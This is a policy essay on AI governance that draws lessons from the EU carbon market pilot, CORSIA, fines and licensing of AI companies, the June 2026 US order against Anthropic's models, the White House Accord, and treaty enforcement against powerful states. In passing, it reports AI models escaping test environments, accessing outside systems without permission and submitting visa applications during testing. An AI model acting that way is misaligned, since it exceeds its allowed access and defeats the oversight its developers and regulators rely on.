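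A fairly small error caused this collapse. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that emissions in the first two years were about 3% below the number of permits issued. But companies could not carry pilot permits over into 2008, so any left at the end would be worthless. Once everyone knew there were more than enough, hardly anyone would pay for one. A threshold for training compute could similarly change nothing if negotiators set it slightly above what developers were going to use anyway.

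*Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009) compared each country's emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the scheme. It concluded that there were surplus permits, but that some of the gap between permits and emissions came from real cuts. It also found "emissions inflation", meaning that some emissions were higher than they would otherwise have been, possibly because companies expected governments to base later allocations on past emissions, which would reward them for polluting more during the pilot.

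The next phase still began on time. The law had already set its start date, and the phase coincided with the years in which EU countries had to meet their Kyoto Protocol targets. In September 2007, pilot permits sold for cents, but contracts for delivery in December 2008 cost around €20, evidently because traders expected the second phase to be stricter. The ban on carrying permits over, which had made the crash worse, also kept the pilot's surplus out of the next phase.

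By then the pilot had produced verified emissions data for thousands of plants, which its designers had lacked. The Commission used these data to cut the allowances in most of the national plans for 2008 to 2012, and the new cap was about 6.5% below 2005 emissions. Poland and Estonia challenged the cuts to their plans, and an EU court annulled the Commission's decisions on both in 2009.

Repairing the scheme took much longer than the pilot. The recession that began in 2008 reduced emissions and created another surplus, of about two billion permits. From 2013 a single EU cap that falls every year replaced the national plans, and in 2019 a reserve began to remove surplus permits automatically. Permits have since sold for as much as €100, and emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme are now about half their 2005 level, partly because renewable energy became cheaper. The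 later stages did arrive and become much stricter, but about a decade later than the pilot's designers had hoped, and a comparable delay could easily be too long for frontier AI.

### CORSIA's compulsory phase

CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, is closer to an AI regime because it depends on agreement among rival states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopted it in October 2016. Airlines must buy carbon credits or use cleaner fuels to compensate for emissions above a baseline. EDF's *CORSIA at a crossroads* (2026) describes three phases. States could choose whether to join the pilot (2021–2023) and the first phase (2024–2026), but the second (2027–2035) is compulsory for states with a larger share of air traffic.

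The baseline was originally the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. Then the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, which would have lowered the average and made the scheme far stricter than intended. In June 2020 ICAO's council used an emergency clause to remove 2020 from the pilot's baseline, according to ICAO (2025). At the scheme's first scheduled review, in 2022, member states set the baseline for later years at 85% of 2019 emissions.

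Suppose emissions were 100 in 2019, 45 in 2020 and 90 in a later year. The original formula would set the baseline at 72.5, and airlines would have to offset 17.5. With a baseline of 85% of 2019 emissions they would have to offset 5, and with 2019 alone they would have to offset nothing. There was a good reason to change the formula after such a shock, but the change adopted for the pilot meant that airlines did not have to offset anything in those three years.

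The pilot was still useful because airlines had to measure and report their emissions. Participation also grew: ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026) counts 88 volunteer states in 2021 and 130 in 2026, though AIN (2026) puts the current number at 126. China, India and Russia were not among the first volunteers. Their absence greatly reduced the scheme's coverage, because it includes a flight only if the countries at both ends take part.

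Emissions passed the baseline for the first time in 2024, when airlines became obliged to offset 55.6 million tonnes, according to IETA (2026), an association of carbon-trading businesses. IETA expects the total for 2024 to 2026 to reach about 200 million tonnes, while EDF expects 100 million to 150 million. Airlines have until January 2028 to meet their offsetting obligations for the three years.

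As of early December 2026, the compulsory phase is due to begin on 1 January 2027. Some countries will remain exempt, including the least developed countries and small island states, according to AeroXplorer's *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem*. The phase is also less binding than it would be under EU law, because ICAO cannot fine an airline and its founding treaty lets a government declare that its own rules differ from an ICAO standard. The start date will therefore pass before anyone knows whether China and India will make their airlines pay, or even whether the volunteers will pay their first bill.

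In 2012 the EU tried to move faster than ICAO by extending its carbon market to all flights into and out of Europe. China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines from complying. The EU then limited the system to flights within Europe while ICAO worked on a global scheme. In July 2026 ICAO issued a formal statement in response to a proposal to widen the European system again, according to its *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026). A renewed dispute could weaken support for CORSIA just as its compulsory phase begins.

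### What keeps a later stage alive

An automatic start date helps mainly because the next stage begins even if governments can't agree. Under the AI Act, the high-risk rules would have started in August 2026 if lawmakers had done nothing, so those who wanted a delay had about eight months to get a new law through Parliament and the Council, and they only just succeeded. In Belfield's plan for an AI agency, by contrast, a failure to agree leaves the world in the current phase. Postponing a treaty date could be harder than delaying the AI Act's rules if every member had to consent, although an unhappy state could threaten to leave.

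Early data makes the next stage easier to design and defend. Verified emissions allowed the Commission to reject inflated national plans, and airlines' reports will help CORSIA in some of the same ways. An AI regime could start by collecting figures on training compute, security and incidents. But the inflated emissions of the European pilot are a reason for governments to be careful how they use such figures. If a developer's future allowance depended on its past compute use, it would have a reason to train more during the pilot.

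Companies that have paid to comply may also defend the next stage, because weaker rules would favour competitors that waited. In 2013 Shell and the German power company E.ON supported a plan to withhold surplus carbon permits, while much of heavy industry opposed it. The European Parliament narrowly rejected the plan that April and approved a revised version in July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted costs under the code of practice, and could have a similar interest in making Meta and Chinese developers bear them too. So far there is little evidence that the three companies are pressing for stricter enforcement. The Omnibus also gave companies a reason to wait, because those that had prepared for August 2026 bore the cost early and gained no advantage over those that had not.

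The missing standards might have done less damage if the AI Act had included a fallback rule that could take effect without further work. Negotiators of an AI treaty could write such a rule in advance. For example, if governments had not agreed on a test for dangerous models by the start date, developers would have to give outside evaluators access to any training run above the compute threshold. Developers would then have a reason to help finish the test, instead of benefiting from the delay.

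Foreign pressure is harder to design against. In the European aviation case, it clearly forced a retreat, because China and the United States could keep their airlines from complying. Its role in delaying the EU's AI Act is less certain. The US government had complained loudly about the rules for general-purpose models, which mostly affect American companies, but those rules were not postponed. The high-risk rules, which were delayed, also burden many European businesses with political influence at home.

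Reviews can tighten rules or loosen them. The Montreal Protocol's reviews repeatedly tightened its limits, whereas CORSIA's gave airlines a looser baseline than the original formula would have. Without reviews, a regime would be stuck with its first mistakes, and aviation did need some relief in 2020. One compromise is to let a majority tighten a rule permanently, but to require a larger majority to loosen it and make any relief expire after a year. Companies would still lobby at every review, but they would have to win again each time to keep the relief.

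## Why is it hard to enforce rules against the largest AI companies?

A stage that starts on time achieves little if companies can afford to ignore its rules. A treaty would leave most enforcement against companies to national regulators. The largest AI developers have more money than these regulators, know far more about their own models, and often have their home government's support. Companies that break the rules are usually fined, but even the highest fine the law allows may cost a frontier developer less than complying.

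### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine is €9 billion. If the company gains €20 billion by breaking the rule, it still keeps €11 billion of that gain, even if it is certain to pay the full fine.

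In practice no fine is certain. If the chance of paying is one in four, the expected cost of a €9 billion fine falls to €2.25 billion, and only a fine of more than €80 billion, or 27% of turnover, would deter the breach. Delay weakens the threat further. The Commission opened its case against Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, paying €9 billion in seven years is equivalent to paying about €4.6 billion today.

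Fines can still deter smaller breaches. The expected fine only has to exceed the extra money a company makes by breaking the rule, which may be much less than the model earns in total. If a required safety test would delay a release by a month and cost the company €1 billion, a €9 billion fine is enough when the chance of paying it is above about 11%. Reporting and testing rules therefore need much less enforcement than a limit on training, which could make a developer fall behind its competitors. This is a good reason to start with reporting and testing, but a regulator that can enforce a reporting rule may still be unable to enforce a limit on training.

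A fast-growing developer's turnover is also a poor guide to how much it could gain by breaking a rule. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. If breaking a rule raised that valuation by 1%, shareholders would gain $14 billion. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would cancel that gain only if turnover were at least about $470 billion.

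The threat of a fine gives an AI company too little reason to guard against the worst accidents, because the company can't lose more than it owns. If one of its models did trillions of dollars of damage, other people would bear most of the cost. Regulators therefore have to stop such accidents before they happen.

### Who holds the evidence

A regulator can fine a company only if it can find a breach and prove it. Chatham House notes that most agencies lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves, and rely on developers' reports or on access that developers choose to give. The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing the AI Act. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. By comparison, industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026.

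These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the problem, since an inspector doesn't have to build a data centre to audit one. In 2014 a small team at West Virginia University tested Volkswagen diesel cars on the road and found that they emitted far more pollution than in the official laboratory test. The scandal that followed cost the company more than €30 billion. But the team had access to the cars. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model once it is on sale, but they cannot see what an unreleased model does inside the company.

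Regulators need companies to report their own failures. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models reached beyond their test environments. A large fine for every incident would give companies a reason to disclose less. A better rule would punish companies lightly for incidents they report and severely for incidents they conceal, though it works only if concealed incidents are sometimes discovered.

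### Dependence, lobbying and the threat to leave

Governments are also customers of AI companies, and they cannot easily threaten to close down a supplier at short notice if they need months to replace it. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop limits on their military use, but he gave some agencies, including the Pentagon, six months to switch.

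Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Meta carried out a similar threat in Canada, where it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in August 2023 instead of paying publishers under a new law. News was a small part of Meta's business there, whereas an AI company that left the EU would lose hundreds of millions of potential customers. A small country acting alone is therefore in a much weaker position than a large bloc.

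The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them, so moving training abroad does not exempt a developer that sells there. But a rule that applies only to training, such as a national cap on compute, gives companies a reason to build their next data centre in another country.

Lobbying costs little compared with what is at stake. Chatham House cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. This is about 0.03% of the capital spending estimated for 2026. Governments are among the most effective lobbyists. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker rules on the models that became the AI Act's general-purpose category.

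### Europe's fines and the American response

Three fines on American technology companies show how far the European Commission has gone in enforcing its newer digital laws. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms. Apple had stopped app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Meta had made users choose between paying and accepting advertising based on their combined personal data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading "verified" badges, a poor public record of its advertisements and obstacles to outside researchers.

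The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The fines on Apple and Meta were each about 0.15%, or roughly half a day's revenue. They may have been small because the companies' duties under the act had applied for only about a year. But the European Commission was also facing new American tariffs at the time, and outsiders can't tell how much this influenced the amounts.

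Both companies still changed their behaviour. Apple announced new rules for app developers in June 2025, as its deadline to comply expired. After that deadline, the Commission could have imposed daily penalties of up to 5% of Apple's average daily turnover, or around €50 million, which would have exceeded the original fine within about ten days. Meta agreed to offer EU users a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. A penalty that grows until the company complies is a stronger threat than a single fine, because the company cannot pay once and carry on as before.

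The US government treated the fines as attacks on the country. The White House called the fines on Apple and Meta a form of "economic extortion". After the fine on X, the US trade representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. That same month, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

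Such threats can work. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has been more resistant. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok, and that August the AI Office began sending formal requests to AI developers. But Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons for the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness. Tariffs on European cars could cost Europe more than a fine would cost the company, and the Commission has to consider this before it acts.

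### Remedies that do not depend on a fine

A regulator can also take away something the company needs, make individual managers answerable, or make breaches harder to hide.

| Remedy | What is at risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | Sales of the new model | Does not stop use inside the company |
| Closing a market | All sales in that country or bloc | Customers lose the product too |
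| Cutting off chips or cloud services | Future training and growth | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Suspending a licence | The right to develop or sell frontier AI | Large companies cope with licensing more easily |
| Personal liability | Managers' money or freedom | Foreign managers may be out of reach |
| Protecting whistleblowers | The company's ability to hide a breach | Someone who knows has to speak |

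Shutting a company out of a market can change its behaviour quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. About four weeks later it restored the service, with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty, and OpenAI appealed.

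Suspending a company's permission to operate a product can cost it far more than a fine, as happened in aviation. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and the direct costs to Boeing were around $20 billion. The criminal fine it agreed to pay in 2021 was $244 million, about an eightieth as much. But licensing had not prevented the crashes. The American regulator lacked the staff and expertise to certify the aircraft alone, so it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work. It also grounded the plane two days after China, which acted first, and a day after the EU. AI regulators could face both problems, a shortage of expertise and a home government reluctant to act against a national champion.

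A government could order chip makers and cloud companies to stop supplying a developer that breaks the rules. A developer that rents its computing power would have to stop almost at once, while one that owns its data centres would fall behind only as competitors bought newer chips. Very few governments could use this power, because the main suppliers are in the United States and Taiwan.

Personal liability punishes the people who make the decision, whereas shareholders pay the company's fines. Under a 2002 American law, chief executives must certify their companies' accounts, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 makes some senior managers criminally liable if their company fails to give the regulator information it demands. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify that a safety report is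 complete. It is much easier for a court to judge whether someone hid a test result than whether a model was safe enough.

Whistleblowers make a company more likely to be fined for breaking a rule. Suppose a breach is worth €5 billion to a company and the maximum fine is €9 billion. At a 20% chance of paying, the expected fine is €1.8 billion, so the company breaks the rule. If protecting whistleblowers raises the chance to 80%, the expected fine is €7.2 billion, which is more than the breach is worth.

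Employees at frontier developers often have a lot to lose by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks but caps fines at $1 million per violation. The American financial regulator goes further by paying informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A 10% share of a €9 billion fine would be €900 million, which would make up for almost any lost career.

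An AI company's employees may know of a danger long before anyone else. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A regulator that had received those warnings could have asked about them before the incidents.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the first time the US government had blocked access to a frontier model. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

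The department relied on export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls applying that law to the mere use of an AI model unprecedented and legally doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order, so lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

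Two weeks later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. The department ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

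The order, a single letter, took two of the world's most capable models off the market within about a day, without a trial or a fine. No EU penalty has worked so fast against a large technology company. The order worked partly because Anthropic is an American company that ran the models on computers it could control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The same letter would have achieved very little if the company had already published the models' weights.

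It is harder to judge whether the order was justified. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and described talks about fixing vulnerabilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On this account, the power worked as intended, because the government found a danger, worked with the company to reduce it and then lifted the block.

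Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained to Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had shown itself willing to remove America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from all foreign use. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, which made political motives easy to suspect. The quick reversal fits the official explanation fairly well, but outsiders can't check that explanation without the order and a published standard for what counts as too dangerous.

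The order also cut off specialists in allied countries who defended computer systems against attack, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If an international regime relied on the US government to restrain American developers, its members would have to accept that the US could do so without consulting anyone.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

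On 2 June, ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the executive order gave national security agencies no authority to approve or block a launch.

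In early August the leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed on a framework that the administration kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement "de facto" licensing and noted that the public still did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

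The American arrangement has much of the force of licensing, because a company now knows what may happen if it ignores the government's concerns. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. A request from an agency that recently took a competitor's models off the market is difficult to refuse. But the arrangement lacks the protections of a real licensing system, which would include a legal duty to apply, criteria for approval and a way to appeal. A later administration could also drop it as informally as it was set up.

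*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had already objected that the executive order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) called it a workable start that failed because it was not mandatory. A law could meet both objections by making review compulsory, publishing the standard, and requiring written reasons and a right of appeal. American courts might also have to decide whether publishing model weights is speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even though the answer is unclear.

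Some companies came to prefer clear rules too. By late June, the administration's policy shifts had left parts of the industry longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should settle the main choices about frontier AI, and that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise that no company can match. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a single federal framework, but the argument about intelligence is good, because a developer can test whether its model helps with a biological weapon but only a government is likely to know who is trying to build one.

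The harm to competition is a more serious worry. Suppose a licence costs €50 million a year in staff, tests and legal advice. This is less than 0.02% of turnover for a company that takes in €300 billion, but half the turnover of one that takes in €100 million. A compute threshold would exempt most small companies, but it would not help a newcomer that was about to cross it and start competing with the leaders. Secret rules make this worse, because a company that was not part of the discussions has to guess what it must do.

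### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost in full:

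1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
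4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Trump called the safety accord he signed with six AI companies "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that the accord mentions no consequence for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies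 were now accepting responsibility for safety.

The external audit may be the weakest layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry one out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then report favourably on them. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined. Financial auditing has the same basic problem, since the audited company pays the auditor. Governments reduce it by licensing auditors and inspecting their work, but the accord contains nothing similar.

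### Does self-regulation adapt faster?

Supporters of the accord see it as a better route than law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. The main argument for self-regulation is speed. Companies can change a voluntary standard in weeks, whereas the EU took years to pass its AI Act and then postponed part of it.

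The accord offers some support for this. Its first layer addresses models that break into outside systems, a problem that had become prominent only that summer. It also requires monitoring from training onwards, not only at release. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed happened during tests, so a review just before release, like the one in the June executive order, could come too late to prevent them. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these tests.

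But five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had made similar promises in 2023, when they joined voluntary White House commitments that included internal and external testing of models before release. Those promises did not prevent the incidents of 2026. By September, Mascellino reports, Anthropic alone had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed the warnings they received, which suggests that lack of information was not the only problem. Under the accord such warnings should go to an independent board committee, which could make them harder to ignore, but the directors still answer to shareholders who gain from a fast release.

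The government soon asked for more than the accord contained. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The instruction came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

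The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, the task force and the companies agreed on the first ones. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also describes them as part of a nonbinding accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

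None of these dates had arrived by early December, so there is no evidence yet that the companies are complying. The deadlines will also be easy to meet. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire a friendly firm on 30 December, let it examine only a few controls, keep the report private and still have done everything it promised. The audits would be more informative if the auditors examined the 2026 incidents, published what had failed and returned six months later to check whether the company had fixed it.

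## Why is it hard to enforce rules against powerful states?

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter. No higher authority can give such an order to the US or Chinese government. If either country broke an AI treaty, other governments would have to persuade it, punish it or physically stop it, and they would bear the burden of whatever they chose.

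### No authority above states

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force against a state, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision, even one about its own conduct. The Council could therefore punish North Korea, but not the United States or China, the two leading AI states.

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness. Its Executive Council would decide whether a country had broken the agreement, and could then call for sanctions or demand that the country give up AI hardware. But the Council can act only with both American and Chinese consent, so either country could block a ruling against itself.

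A government can also leave a treaty. Arms control agreements typically let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice. Scher and colleagues propose stricter terms for leaving, but a government determined to leave might ignore them.

Even governments that could punish a breach may prefer to let others do it. Suppose stopping a breach is worth $1 billion to each of 20 countries, and one country could stop it with a trade embargo that costs it $5 billion. Together the countries would gain $20 billion, but no country would gain enough to act alone. They could split the cost at $250 million each, but each would save money by leaving the others to pay.

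### Management or punishment?

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, because a government lacks the money or skill to comply, or because circumstances change faster than it can adapt. On this view, sanctions are expensive and mostly irrelevant, and members should instead clarify the rules, make one another's conduct visible and help those who fall behind.

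In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop producing CFCs by the Montreal Protocol's deadline. Other members arranged money to close its CFC factories and restricted its CFC exports in the meantime. Production ended in 2000.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom disagreed. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), they argued that governments comply with treaties so often because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it makes members change what they would otherwise do. The deeper the treaty, the more a member gains by cheating while others comply, and the larger the punishment needed to deter it. A small penalty could stop a state from skipping a report to save $1 million, but it would take a much larger one to stop a state that could take the lead in AI by breaking a training limit.

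The two theories fit different stages of an AI regime. Early breaches would often be like those the Chayeses describe, with governments disagreeing about what counts as a serious incident or lacking the staff to collect reports. A limit on training is a deep commitment, and the United States and China have the money and expertise to obey it. If either exceeded it by a wide margin, the breach would probably be deliberate.

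### North Korea and Iran

In March 1993, after IAEA inspectors found a mismatch in its plutonium declaration, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors less suited to making weapons material. The deal managed the problem more than it punished North Korea, and it stopped plutonium production for about eight years.

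The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea left the NPT with one day's notice, arguing that it had served the rest of the required notice period in 1993. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after the first nuclear test in October 2006. Later sanctions cut off most of the country's legal exports, but it tested five more weapons. China had limited the earlier sanctions because it feared a collapse on its border, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. Fourteen years passed between the inspectors' discovery and the first test, so lack of time can't explain the failure.

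The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began with a more promising design. Iran limited its enrichment and other countries lifted sanctions. The negotiators also made sure that no veto could block the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

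The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. It then threatened foreign companies that kept trading with Iran, and European governments could not protect them. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about another year, then exceeded them. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the 30-day procedure, and the sanctions returned automatically because no country could veto them. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and the procedure could not force them to comply.

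Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. American attacks continued in October 2026, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster PressTV reports in *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) that Iran rejected the IAEA's demand to resume routine inspections, calling normal safeguards under attack "materially impracticable".

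In late November 2026, Iran was still a party to the NPT, and it said that month that it had not suspended its commitments (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, 2026). But withdrawal bills are before its parliament, and a senior member says deputies have the will to pass them, according to a report in the Russian magazine Profil (Церковный, *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, 2026). Russia and China do not support withdrawal, according to *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* (Мельникова, 2026). Bombing may have set Iran's nuclear programme back, but it also led to inspectors losing the access they would need to confirm this.

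### The United States after the Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. When the court ruled it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and withdrew its general consent to be sued there.

In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. That October, 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a resolution urging full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. Congress approved another $100 million for the rebels the same year. It ended military aid in 1988, after a scandal over secret funding and during regional peace talks. Both probably influenced that decision much more than the judgment did. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government,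 friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim for compensation.

China responded similarly in 2016, when a tribunal ruled against its claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in the case, and it declared the ruling void. Both countries do obey many international rulings, but either could well defy an AI court that ordered it to stop a training run it considered vital to national security.

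### Trade retaliation with and without a referee

The World Trade Organization (WTO) could put pressure on large states without a police force. A panel of experts judged whether a government had broken the rules, and the losing side could appeal. If the government lost the appeal and did not change its policy, the WTO could let the injured country raise tariffs by an amount that matched the harm.

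In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on steel. The World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, aimed partly at states that mattered in the coming election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs that December. Enforcement worked, but it took 21 months, and the United States did not have to compensate anyone for the harm already done.

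Small countries found retaliation much less useful. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators capped its retaliation at $21 million a year. This was far too little to worry the US government, which had still not settled the dispute more than a decade later.

The United States then blocked new appointments to the appeals body, which it accused of exceeding its powers, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear cases. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its newer steel tariffs. China, the EU and others had put tariffs on American goods in 2018, within months of the American ones and without waiting for a ruling.

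Without a referee for trade disputes, governments still retaliated, and did so faster and with less restraint. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods to 145% and 125% within days, then cut most of them a month later. China put further pressure on Washington by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many motors and electronic components need. With no ruling on who had broken which rule, each government decided for itself how much retaliation was fair.

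### How quickly could a state break out?

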